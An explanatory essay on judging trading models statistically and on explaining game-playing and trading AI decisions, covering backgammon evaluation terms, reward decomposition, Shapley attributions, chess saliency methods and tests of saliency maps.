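The profit or loss on a single trade is almost no evidence of whether the decision was good. In the example, the fund expects to make $15 on its $150,000 after costs, but the share's ordinary movement over ten minutes typically changes the value of that position by about $450 in either direction. If prices follow a bell curve, the trade makes money only about 51 per cent of the time.

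The fund therefore has to judge many trades together. After n independent trades, luck typically shifts the share of winners by 0.5/√n. The usual statistical test requires a result 1.96 times that far from 50 per cent. For a model that wins 51 per cent of the time, this means 0.01 = 1.96 × 0.5/√n, so n is 9,604. With that many trades, the model still has only a 50 per cent chance of passing, because its results scatter around 51 per cent. An 80 per cent chance requires ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/0.01)², or 19,600 trades.

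At one trade a day, with 250 trading days in a year, the test takes 78 years. A model that trades 500 shares every day would need only 40 days if its trades were independent, but shares tend to rise and fall together. If the trades' results have an average correlation of just 0.05, a day's 500 trades carry as much information as 500/(1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 19 independent ones, and the test takes roughly four years. Passing it wouldn't prove that the model makes money, since a model can lose more on its losing trades than it gains on the 51 per cent it wins.

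The market can also change during those four years. The best play for an opening 4-1 in backgammon stays the best no matter how many people know it, but a profitable trading pattern attracts other traders, who move the price until the pattern fades. McLean and Pontiff measured this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* for 97 variables that researchers had found to predict share returns. The returns were 26 per cent lower in the years after the original data ended and 58 per cent lower after publication. Luck in the original data explains at most 26 points of the 58-point fall, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 to investors who traded on the published research. A signal that was sound when the model learned it may therefore no longer be a good reason to buy.

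### How well the models predict

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, ran the standard comparison of forecasting models. They forecast returns a month ahead for nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. The inputs were economic indicators, each company's industry, and company characteristics such as size and recent returns. The models included ordinary linear regression, versions of it that shrink or compress the inputs, decision trees and neural networks.

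Gu and colleagues scored each model on years it had not trained on, using

R² = 1 − Σ(actual return − forecast)² / Σ(actual return)²

A model that always forecasts zero scores 0, and a perfect model scores 100 per cent. Mirova, an investment firm, summarises the research in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*. Ordinary regression on all of the more than 900 predictors scored below zero. Shrinking or compressing the inputs raised the score to about 0.26 per cent, and trees and neural networks scored 0.33 to 0.40 per cent.

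Even a strong result, such as an R² of 0.40 per cent, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.063. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, that means getting the direction right 52 per cent of the time. A fund that spreads its money over thousands of shares can profit from that, but the forecast for any one share is unreliable.

In every method that Gu and colleagues tried, the most important signals were variations on momentum (whether a share has recently done well), liquidity (how easily people can trade it) and volatility (how much its price swings). To measure a signal's importance, the researchers set it to zero throughout the data and recorded how much the R² fell. This accurately shows how much a signal matters to a model's forecasts as a whole, but not why the model rated one share highly in one month, when momentum may have favoured a low rating.

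Trees and neural networks made better forecasts because they could use interactions between signals. For instance, a fall in the share price last month might predict a rebound if the company is small but not if it is large. These interactions also make the forecasts harder to break down into separate reasons.

Reported profits are much larger for more recent models. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) forecasts a share's return by finding past price charts that look like its current one. It reports its results as Sharpe ratios, which divide a strategy's average return above a safe investment by its volatility. A version trained only on data from before 2001 had a ratio of 8.49 from 2001 to 2009, 7.91 from 2010 to 2017, and 4.41 from 2018 to 2025. Retraining on later data raised the ratio for 2010–2025 from 5.51 to 6.79. Even the lowest of these ratios is far higher than luck could explain. But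 the ratios come from portfolios that give the smallest companies the same weight as the largest, and a large fund can't put much money into tiny companies without moving their prices.

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* warns that sorting shares by forecast can concentrate a portfolio in shares that are hard to trade. It finds good support for machine learning in historical tests and simulated portfolios, but treats performance in live trading as an open question.

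Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, show how much a strategy's returns can depend on the shares and years chosen. They examined about 200 published strategies that buy shares with one characteristic and bet against shares with the opposite one. The median strategy earned 48 basis points a month across all shares through 2005, but only 7 basis points, before trading costs, among roughly the 3,000 largest companies after 2005.

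Chen and Welch also tested how much of that remainder was luck by using t-statistics, which divide a strategy's average return by its standard error. If 200 strategies were all worthless, their t-statistics would still have a variance of about 1. The actual variance was 1.09, so only about 8 per cent of it (1 − 1/1.09) reflected real differences between strategies. After adjusting for this, they cut the best strategy's return from 66 basis points a month to 6. However, they tested the published signals one at a time, and they note that machine-learning combinations seem to recover some of the return.

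### Does a signal need an economic reason?

Many researchers think a fund should trust a signal only if there is an economic reason for it to work. One kind of reason is risk. For example, the signal may pick out shares that do badly in a recession, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. The other is mispricing, where investors make a predictable mistake, such as paying too little attention when a company announces that it will buy back its own shares.

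One argument for requiring a reason is that meaningless patterns are easy to find. In Tuck School of Business' *Finance Questions, Answered*, the finance professor Juhani Linnainmaa describes a classroom demonstration in which he makes up 10,000 nonsense trading rules on a spreadsheet, tests them and always finds about 500 that appear to beat the market. A test with a 5 per cent error rate should produce about that many. The best of many worthless rules can look excellent. Harvey (2015) used 200 random series with a true average return of zero and a volatility of 15 per cent. Over ten years, the luckiest of 200 such series would typically gain about 13 per cent a year.

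Finance researchers have run a search like this on a large scale. *Backtesting*, an article on how to adjust for such searches, counts at least 316 factors that they have tested. The usual standard is a t-statistic of about 2, which about 16 of 316 worthless factors would meet by chance. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argue that a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3.0, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. The model that wins 51 per cent of its trades would need 22,500 trades, instead of 9,604, to have an even chance of passing the 3.0 threshold.

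Harvey and colleagues would accept a lower hurdle for a factor derived from economic theory, because they think theory rules out most candidates in advance and so fewer pass by luck. If they are right, an economic reason should predict which signals will last, as well as reassuring investors.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann tested that prediction in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022). They took 242 figures, nearly all from company accounts, and had a computer combine them in about 29,000 ways without regard to meaning. Some combinations were simple ratios, such as debt to assets, and others were changes, such as the rise in inventory divided by the previous year's sales. They ranked shares by each combination, then simulated buying the tenth at one end of the ranking and betting against the tenth at the other.

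They then matched each published predictor with every combination that had a t-statistic beyond 2 over the same years, usually about 6,000. They scaled all the returns to 100 basis points a month in the original period and compared the later returns. The trader Samir Varma reports in *The Emperor Has No Alpha* that, in the December 2025 version, the published predictors kept 56 per cent of their original return and the mined ones kept 50 or 51 per cent. The difference was within the margin of error. After a further adjustment for company size, valuation and momentum, the mined predictors did slightly better.

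An earlier version of the paper sorted 173 published predictors by the explanation researchers had given for them. The 34 attributed to risk lost about 66 per cent of their return after the period originally studied, compared with 43 per cent for the others. Chance could explain the difference between the groups, but not the risk group's decline. Returns also fell for predictors backed by mathematical theory. One, based on companies' real-estate holdings, came with a detailed model of the whole economy matched to US data, but later earned only 0.08 per cent a month.

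Chen and colleagues conclude that academics have mistaken mispricing for risk, since a return that compensates for real risk should not vanish when people read about it. The investment firm Alpha Architect disagrees, arguing that publication may attract investors who are happy to bear the risk for the extra return, and that their money pushes up the price and shrinks the return for later investors. If so, the risk explanation could be true even though the signal fades, but a fund still couldn't use that explanation to pick lasting signals.

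Predictors whose discoverers offered no explanation kept between 9 and 31 percentage points more of their return, depending on the measure. Varma infers that less theory is better, which goes further than the paper does. Chen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may come from the type of data, since many of those predictors use past share prices, which the mined combinations left out.

The results also have limits that apply to both sides. The published predictors date from 1973 to 2016, before most of finance adopted machine learning. The returns are also so noisy that a five-year average has a standard error of 45 basis points a month, nearly as large as the 48 that Chen and Welch's median strategy earned in its best period. So the comparison can support conclusions about the predictors as a group, but hardly any about a particular one.

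Choosing what to search seems to require some economic sense. Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the abbreviations that identify shares on an exchange. The portfolios that had done well in the original years earned about nothing afterwards. A person can know beforehand that company accounts, unlike ticker letters, contain information about future returns, without being able to explain why any particular ratio predicts them.

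Varma also quotes Peter Brown, co-chief executive of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Brown argues that other traders long ago used up the strong signals that made obvious sense, so many of the strong ones that remain are signals nobody understands. The decline after publication fits this argument, although Brown's own evidence is private.

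## Comparing two moves through the terms of the evaluation

An evaluation function is much easier to turn into reasons when a person chose and named its terms. Hans Berliner began writing a backgammon program with such terms, called BKG, at Carnegie-Mellon University in 1974. BKG gives every legal move a number, as TD-Gammon later did, but it builds the number from features that any backgammon player would recognise.

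### What BKG adds up

*Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (Berliner, 1977) describes the main features. To measure the danger to a lone checker, BKG goes through the opponent's possible rolls, finds the best way to hit with each, and works out the chance of a hit and how much ground BKG would lose. To measure a wall, it looks up how many of the 36 rolls a trapped checker could legally play. If six points in a row directly in front of the checker are blocked, it can play none of them. BKG stores this count for every pattern of up to seven blocking points within twelve spaces, 3,302 patterns in all. Once the two sides have passed each other, BKG only needs to estimate who is ahead in the race.

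At first BKG multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. But a fixed weight can only reflect a feature's average importance, and a wall is worth nothing once every enemy checker has gone past it. Berliner therefore sorted positions into classes, each with its own weights. The program played better, but it behaved oddly near the borders between classes. For example, it tended to keep enemy checkers trapped even when releasing them would have led to a race it was winning.

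Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, calls this the blemish effect and illustrates it with a chess king, which belongs in a corner for most of the game and in the centre near the end. Suppose a program gives a bonus of 40 centipawns for a king in the corner while more than half of the original 32 pieces and pawns remain, and nothing after that. With 17 left, an exchange of rooks leaves 15 and removes the bonus. The program will accept almost 40 centipawns of damage elsewhere to avoid the exchange, even if it can only delay it briefly. If the bonus is instead 40 centipawns times the share of pieces and pawns still on the board, the same exchange lowers it by only 2.5 centipawns.

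Berliner's solution was a method he called SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients. The value of a position is

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

Each F measures a feature. Each A is usually an application coefficient, a multiplier that changes slowly during the game and adjusts how much the feature matters. *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* (Berliner, 1979) suggests the stage of the game as one such coefficient for chess. Another is how decisively one side is winning, measured as (W − L)/(W + L), where W and L are the winner's and loser's scores. Scores of 60 and 40 give 0.2, and scores of 90 and 10 give 0.8. Berliner found that a game usually has dozens of useful features but only about six or fewer of these coefficients.

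With SNAC, BKG's score rose from 45 to 66 per cent on a set of textbook problems and from 56 to 78 per cent against the best commercial backgammon machine. The newer versions also had 15 to 20 per cent more backgammon knowledge, but Berliner thought this could not account for the difference. In July 1979 BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match. BKG had luckier rolls, and Berliner's own analysis found that Villa had played better.

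*Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) describes a move from the first game of that match. BKG had rolled a 4-2 and had to leave a checker alone. It left one that 13 of Villa's 36 rolls would hit, although another play would have left one that only 11 would hit. That apparently safer play would also have left two checkers on the 9-point, far from any friendly point, and moving them later would probably have exposed one of them. BKG has separate named terms for present and future risk, so "it took a slightly bigger risk now to avoid a worse one later" is sound backgammon advice and also accurately describes the program's arithmetic.

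### Why that move and not this one?

BKG had about 30 of these functions, so someone still had to find the two that decided the move. In *Computer Backgammon*, Berliner sketched a future version that would let a player choose questions from a list and would give answers such as that the player's blockade was "moderately strong". Berliner and Ackley (1982), in *The QBKG System*, presented a program that answers the contrastive question of why it chose one move and not another.

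QBKG arranges its evaluation as a tree. Broad concepts sit near the top, and each one branches into narrower concepts that contribute to it. To compare two moves, the program takes the difference between them at each concept and works downwards:

1. It looks for differences at the top level that are larger than a threshold.
2. If only one difference is that large, it moves down to the parts of that concept and looks again.
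3. Once more than one difference is large enough, it stops and reports those.

The threshold has to change at lower levels, because a narrow concept may be multiplied by a weight when it feeds into the one above. If the threshold is 10 at the top and a concept has a weight of 3, the threshold below it is 10/3, or about 3.3, because a difference of 10/3 there changes the value above by 10.

The blocking and running moves from the first example can show the whole procedure, with invented numbers. Suppose the concept of holding the opponent back has a weight of 3:

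| Level | Concept | Block minus run | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Holding the opponent back | +24 | 10 |
| Top | Freeing the rear checkers | −8 | 10 |
| Top | Avoiding a gammon | −1 | 10 |
| Below "holding the opponent back" | Strength of the wall | +6 | 3.3 |
| Below "holding the opponent back" | Chance of extending the wall | +4 | 3.3 |
| Below "holding the opponent back" | Spare checkers | −2 | 3.3 |

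Only one difference at the top level exceeds 10, so the program examines the three parts of that term. Their differences add up to 8, and multiplying by the weight of 3 gives the 24 at the top level. Two of the three exceed 3.3, so the program can report that the block makes a stronger wall and gives a better chance of extending it.

This explanation is contrastive, and the terms it lists did raise the block's score. But it omits the best argument for running, that it frees a rear checker, because the difference on that term is 8, below the threshold of 10. A player tempted to run would probably have wanted to know about it.

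An explanation can omit a small risk in the same way. Suppose a player rolls a 6-1 and could either run one checker from point 17 to point 24 or bring two checkers together on point 18. If the better move carries a slightly higher risk of a hit, but the difference is below the threshold, the explanation leaves it out. That difference matters to someone learning to weigh such risks, even if it is too small to change the choice.

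A threshold can also hide the reason altogether. If one move is better by 4 in each of ten concepts, its total lead is 40, but none of the ten differences reaches the threshold of 10, so the program would report nothing.

Berliner and Ackley report that QBKG produces critical analyses of possible moves in a wide variety of positions. The analyses are faithful by design, since the program takes its reasons from the same numbers it uses to rank the moves. Whether an analysis convinces players depends instead on how it reads.

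### Splitting up the reward

A program that learns from rewards usually has no such tree, but engineers can give it named terms by splitting up the reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a 2019 paper, showed how. An ordinary program of this kind estimates one number for each action, the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. With reward decomposition, it learns a separate estimate for each type of reward, and the estimates add up to the total:

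Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and each numbered Q estimates one type of reward. To compare two actions, the program subtracts the other action's estimates from those of the chosen action. Each positive difference is an advantage of the chosen action, and each negative one is a disadvantage.

Reward decomposition can separate the price, cost and risk that the trading policy in the previous section combined. Suppose the policy prefers buying 1,000 shares to doing nothing, and the differences are:

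| Type of reward | Buying minus doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Profit from price changes | +$9 |
| Lower penalty for risk | +$6 |
| Rebates from the exchange | +$1 |
| Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices | −$6 |
| Pushing up the price by buying | −$4 |
| Interest on borrowed cash | −$1 |

Buying comes out $5 ahead. To shorten the list, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds the total of all the disadvantages. The disadvantages here total $11. The price profit alone isn't enough, but $9 and $6 make $15, so the explanation is that the policy bought for both reasons.

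The explanation's negative part shows why every one of those advantages is needed. Without the smallest, $6, the advantages in the set total $9. The program then looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that totals more than $9. Fees and the effect on the price come to $10, so the explanation includes those two and omits the interest and the rebates. Unlike QBKG's threshold, this rule guarantees that the listed advantages are large enough to justify the preference. It also guarantees that the explanation includes at least one disadvantage whenever the action has any.

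The guarantee only holds for the numbers the program has learned, so the separate estimates have to be right. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an earlier method, HRA, got them badly wrong because it trained each estimate as if the program would act for that reward alone. In a small grid game, treasure was worth 15 points and ended the game, and gold was worth 10. Standing directly below the treasure, the HRA program kept walking into a wall until the game ran out. HRA had trained the gold estimate as if the program would go for the gold next, and the treasure estimate as if it would go for the treasure. The two estimates added up to more for walking into the wall than for taking the treasure at once, so the program never went for either.

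Juozapaitis and colleagues corrected this by choosing the next action first, on the total, and then training every estimate on that same action. The target for reward type c is

r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a⁺ is the action with the highest total there. The constant γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. They proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the program keeps them in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid game a network trained this way ended up with almost no error.

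They also used the method to look for faults. In a simulated moon landing, engineers had added small rewards for flying slowly and getting closer to the pad, to make learning easier. The program landed safely, but the decomposition showed that these added rewards determined almost all its decisions, even near the ground. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered, though anyone watching might have said that the program fired its engine to avoid a crash. In a version trained with HRA, some estimates for penalties came out positive, which should be impossible. The researchers traced these estimates, which a single total would have hidden, to an error that the training procedure had amplified.

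Those cases involved experts, but Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 non-experts on a simple strategy game. Some saw bars for each type of reward, some saw maps of the parts of the screen that had affected the program, some saw both and some saw neither. People who saw both understood the program better than people who saw neither. The two displays complement each other. In the trading example, the bars show the policy's estimate of $9 from price changes but not which market data produced that estimate.

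For this reason, later researchers have often combined the method with others. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several such combinations. It also describes a 2024 method that predicts a series of future rewards separately, so that an explanation can show the predicted timing of each reward. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) extends reward decomposition to several cooperating programs that adjust how a system encodes extended-reality content.

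### Do the terms help people play?

Michie wanted machines that could teach people. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) tested whether the terms of a chess evaluation can do this. They used the evaluation that experts had written by hand for Stockfish, which combined more than 100 factors, such as how many moves a player has and how exposed the king is. Their system put the factors on a common scale, picked the largest and turned them into sentences with ready-made wording. If a player proposed a move from the worst third of those available, the system gave a reason against it.

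The 60 participants knew the rules but were not experts. On each of three consecutive days they played nine endgames against Stockfish, each winnable in fewer than five moves. Any help came only in the middle three games, so the other six measured what they had learned. One group practised without help, and a second saw the best move highlighted. A third also received reasons taken from Stockfish's evaluation. The last group received those reasons plus others that Das and Chernova had added about captures, checks and checkmates.

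People who saw only the reasons from the evaluation did not do significantly better than people who saw only the best move, or even than people who had no help. The group with the added reasons won significantly more than both the best-move group and the group without help. Its moves were also significantly better than those of the group without help, but not significantly better than those of the best-move group.

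Das and Chernova conclude that reasons can improve people's play if they cover the game completely enough. The evidence for this is rather thin. Each group had about 15 people, and the difference between the two groups that received reasons was not significant. The added reasons also sometimes told players that a checkmate was less than three moves away, which is useful in itself.

The choice of positions may explain why the evaluation's own terms helped so little. When a win is fewer than five moves away, an engine can find it by search, and Stockfish's evaluation had no term for checkmate. The best move in these positions was usually best because it led to mate, though "This gives your pieces more moves" may also have been true in many of them. A line of moves would have been a more faithful explanation. A fairer test would use quiet positions, where the evaluation decides the choice.

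On all three days, the group given the added reasons was more confident that it had improved than the groups without reasons. From the second day, it was also more confident than the group given only reasons from the evaluation, although the games didn't show a difference in improvement between those two groups.

### When the terms have no names

These methods work only if somebody has named the terms. QBKG could not explain a move by TD-Gammon, because the hidden units in TD-Gammon's network have no names. A program can find its own way to split up a reward. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods for doing this without prior knowledge of the game performed worse, and they propose a better one. But even a perfect split shows only that the chosen action gains 9 on the first part and loses 6 on the second,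 and a person still has to work out what the parts are.

Stockfish's developers gave up the named terms in its evaluation to make the program stronger. On 6 August 2020 they added a neural network that evaluates positions from basic inputs such as where the pieces stand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* contrasts the network with the older evaluation, which experts had built from chess concepts and tuned by testing. The program contained both for almost three years. According to Soszynski's *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, the developers removed the old evaluation from the development version on 11 July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up of the remaining code two days later. Version 16.1 was the first official release without the old evaluation.

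By then the old evaluation made up about a quarter of the program's code, but Stockfish used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough estimate was enough. *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers' note on the change, estimates that removing it weakened the program by about 2 rating points. A copy of the project's wiki, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, rates the old evaluation about 250 points below the network, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about 81 per cent of the points available.

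The old evaluation had a readable breakdown. A University of Vermont course page describes it as a sum of named terms, each being White's value minus Black's. A copy of the old source code, *nlproject / src /evaluate.cpp*, shows that the program could record separate scores for material, mobility, threats, passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and space, among others. Each side had its own scores, with one value for the middle of the game and one for the end.

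That breakdown could have explained more of the earlier example, where a rook move led to a position worth 20 centipawns and a pawn move to one worth 12. The eight-centipawn difference might have been 14 for mobility, minus 4 for king safety and minus 2 for space. A player can't use the weights behind those numbers any more than TD-Gammon's, since the developers tuned them by playing test games. But the player could learn that the rook move gives the pieces more freedom and makes the king slightly less safe, and look for that trade-off in the next game. The neural network evaluates positions much more accurately, but it doesn't calculate a mobility score that Stockfish could print.

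## Explaining a decision from outside: input scores and simpler models

Anyone can take a piece off the board and see how much Stockfish's evaluation changes, even when a neural network produces that evaluation. Attribution methods do roughly the same thing, changing a program's inputs and scoring each one by how much it contributed to the output. Another approach trains a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model that imitates the original, and uses it as the explanation. Neither approach requires understanding how the network works inside.

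### Splitting the credit for a trade

Many attribution methods use Shapley values, a tool from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the model's output. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of inputs that leaves out i

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The last bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The fractions weight the sets so that φᵢ is the average of this change over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

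Suppose a trading system forecasts a share's price from its trading volume, the share price of a rival company and the price of an industry fund. All three signals are one standard deviation above average. The system adds 1 basis point for volume and 2 for the rival's price, and gives the fund a weight of zero, so the forecast is 3 basis points. The rival's price and the fund's price tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.8, and volume is unrelated to either.

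To calculate v(S), somebody has to decide what to put in place of the unknown signals. One choice is the best guess from the known ones. If only the fund's reading of 1 is known, the best guess for the rival is 0.8, and the expected forecast is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The six possible orders then give:

| Order in which the signals become known | Volume adds | Rival adds | Fund adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, rival, fund | 1 | 2 | 0 |
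| Volume, fund, rival | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Rival, volume, fund | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rival, fund, volume | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fund, volume, rival | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Fund, rival, volume | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The fund receives 0.8 basis points of credit for a forecast that doesn't use it. If the fund's price feed broke, the forecast would stay at 3, and an engineer who trusted these scores would waste time on the feed. The scores of 1.2 for the rival and 0.8 for the fund are also hard to tell apart from those of a system that gave each a weight of 1, where each would get 1 basis point of credit.

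Researchers call these conditional Shapley values. To compute marginal Shapley values, they instead fill in the unknown signals from past data without regard to the known ones. Here that gives 1, 2 and 0, which matches the weights. But it requires running the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a sharply rising rival and a flat fund. This is harmless for a weighted sum, but a neural network that wasn't trained on such a combination might output almost anything.

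Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe the fund's problem in a real model that predicts deaths. The model did not use body mass index directly, but body mass index still received a high conditional value because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. Marginal values suit someone who wants to know what the model computes, while conditional values can be more useful for learning what information a decision reflects, such as whether a lender's model relies on a protected characteristic through a correlated input. Marginal values are the better fit for explaining what produced a trade, provided the model behaves sensibly on odd combinations of inputs.

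With fifty signals there are 2⁵⁰ sets, about 1.1 quadrillion, so practical methods estimate the scores or take shortcuts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of these methods. Even for tree models, which have a fast calculation, SHAP has marginal and conditional versions, and a chart labelled "SHAP" may not show which one it uses.

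*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) calls SHAP's rankings trustworthy, and reports that the same few features rank highest across cryptocurrencies and behave as market theory predicts. These findings are good evidence that the rankings are stable and plausible, but they don't show which of two correlated features the model used, since the two would also appear together every time.

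Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, because each answers a slightly different question. They want researchers to report the assumptions along with the scores.

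The forecast is also only one step toward a trade. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore distinguishes between an input's effects on a program's actions, its results and its predictions. For funds, *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) similarly distinguishes a signal's contribution to a model's output from its contribution to the portfolio's performance, so it traces each signal's effect through holdings, trading and returns.

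### Taking pieces off a chessboard

In chess, the obvious way to remove an input is to remove a piece. But a piece can matter to a position for reasons unrelated to the move being explained. A side that loses its queen is worse off whatever it plays, so a method that only measures how far the evaluation falls will mark the queen as important for nearly every move.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, to deal with this. It needs only the program's score Q for each legal move, and works as follows:

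1. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen move is P = exp(Q of that move) / Σ exp(Q), with the sum running over all the moves.
2. It removes one piece, gets new scores and records how far the chosen move's share has fallen. This drop is Δp.
3. It leaves out the chosen move, works out shares for the others in the same way, and measures how much those shares have changed with D = Σ p′ · ln(p′/p). Here p is a move's share before the removal and p′ its share afterwards. It converts D to K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if the other moves kept their shares and gets smaller the more they changed.
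4. The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either number is low.

An invented position with three legal moves shows the effect:

| Piece removed | Chosen move | Second move | Third move | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | −2 | | | |
| Knight | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Queen | 0 | −1 | −4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pawn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

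Removing either the knight or the queen lowers the chosen move's score by 2 points. But removing the queen lowers every move's score equally, so SARFA gives the queen a score of zero. The pawn was only blocking the third move, so removing it leaves the chosen move as good as before, and K reduces the pawn's score from 0.46 to 0.33. That score is still above zero, so SARFA can highlight a fairly irrelevant piece.

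Puri and colleagues tested the scores by giving 15 puzzles to 40 club-level players. Each puzzle came either with no help or with a saliency map, which colours each square by its score. Some maps came from SARFA and others from two earlier methods, one by Greydanus and colleagues and one by Iyer and colleagues.

| Help | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA map | 72% | 67 seconds |
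| Greydanus map | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer map | 25% | 102 seconds |

Players did worse with either of the two older kinds of map than with no map, so a bad explanation evidently hurts a player's performance. The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than nothing, but its own figures show they were worse.

The gain from SARFA is harder to interpret. The researchers computed each map for Stockfish's move, which in a puzzle is the solution, so a good map highlights the pieces involved. Players may have solved more puzzles because the map gave them a hint, just as Das and Chernova's players were told of an approaching checkmate.

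In a second test, three strong players marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles, and the researchers compared the majority view with SARFA's scores. The result was 0.92 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, meaning that a marked piece outscored an unmarked one about 92 per cent of the time. The result did not change when the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position. However, agreement with experts measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the experts marked what makes the move good, which may differ from what led the program to choose it.

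SARFA also has limitations that Puri and colleagues acknowledge. It can't remove a king or score an empty square, although an open file is often the main reason for a rook move. It removes only one piece at a time, so if two rooks guard the same square and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing and both get a score near zero.

### Checking the maps against the game

Saliency maps became popular for programs that learn to play Atari video games from the screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel at the side so the ball bounces behind the wall. Maps of a trained program highlight the area around the tunnel, and people concluded that the program had learned to aim at tunnels.

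Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers had supported claims like this. They found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could hardly have been tested. For example, one was that a program had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment would show that it hadn't.

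Atrey and colleagues then ran the missing experiments in versions of two games that let them change the state of play directly. If the program aims at tunnels, the map should highlight the area around a tunnel wherever it is. When they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole screen, the bright patch around the tunnel no longer appeared in the same form. The program had apparently learned something about that part of the screen. The map may have correctly shown which pixels mattered, but people still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

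In the second game, Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score lit up on the map almost as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers fixed the score, reset it, made it run backwards or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected the program's results by very different amounts, but the brightness of the score followed nearly the same course each time, so nobody could have learned from the map how much the program depended on the score. In a third test, measurements showed almost no relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness, although the idea that enemies light up as they come close had looked right to people watching the game.

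Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by experiment. Their evidence covers two games and one kind of learning program, but the need to test such claims doesn't depend on the game. According to *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), the work that introduced Greydanus-style maps had verified them in only one case, where the researchers had added the important feature to the picture themselves. The 2026 paper provides a simulated Atari console whose workings are fully known, so researchers can check whether a map is correct.

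In Connect Four, two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to get four in a row. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to avoid the problem of impossible inputs. They trained a program while randomly hiding the colours of up to half the pieces, so a board with missing colours was a normal input for it. The program could still tell which squares were full, so it could always make a legal move. Hiding the colours made it a weaker player. It beat a standard search program in 66 per cent of games, compared with 94 per cent for a version trained with full information, though none of the researchers could beat it.

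They checked the attributions in two ways. The first check used 500 positions where the program was about to win and was at least 90 per cent sure of its move. The natural reason for such a move is the three pieces it completes into a line. Shapley values, estimated from boards with at least half the colours showing, put two or more of those three pieces at the top in at least 75 per cent of positions. Several cruder, faster methods did much better.

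Full Shapley values did poorly because calculating them also requires the program's output on boards with almost no colours. The program's choices on those boards were close to random, so including them added mostly noise. The mathematical fairness guarantees of Shapley values are of little use when the formula's inputs are meaningless.

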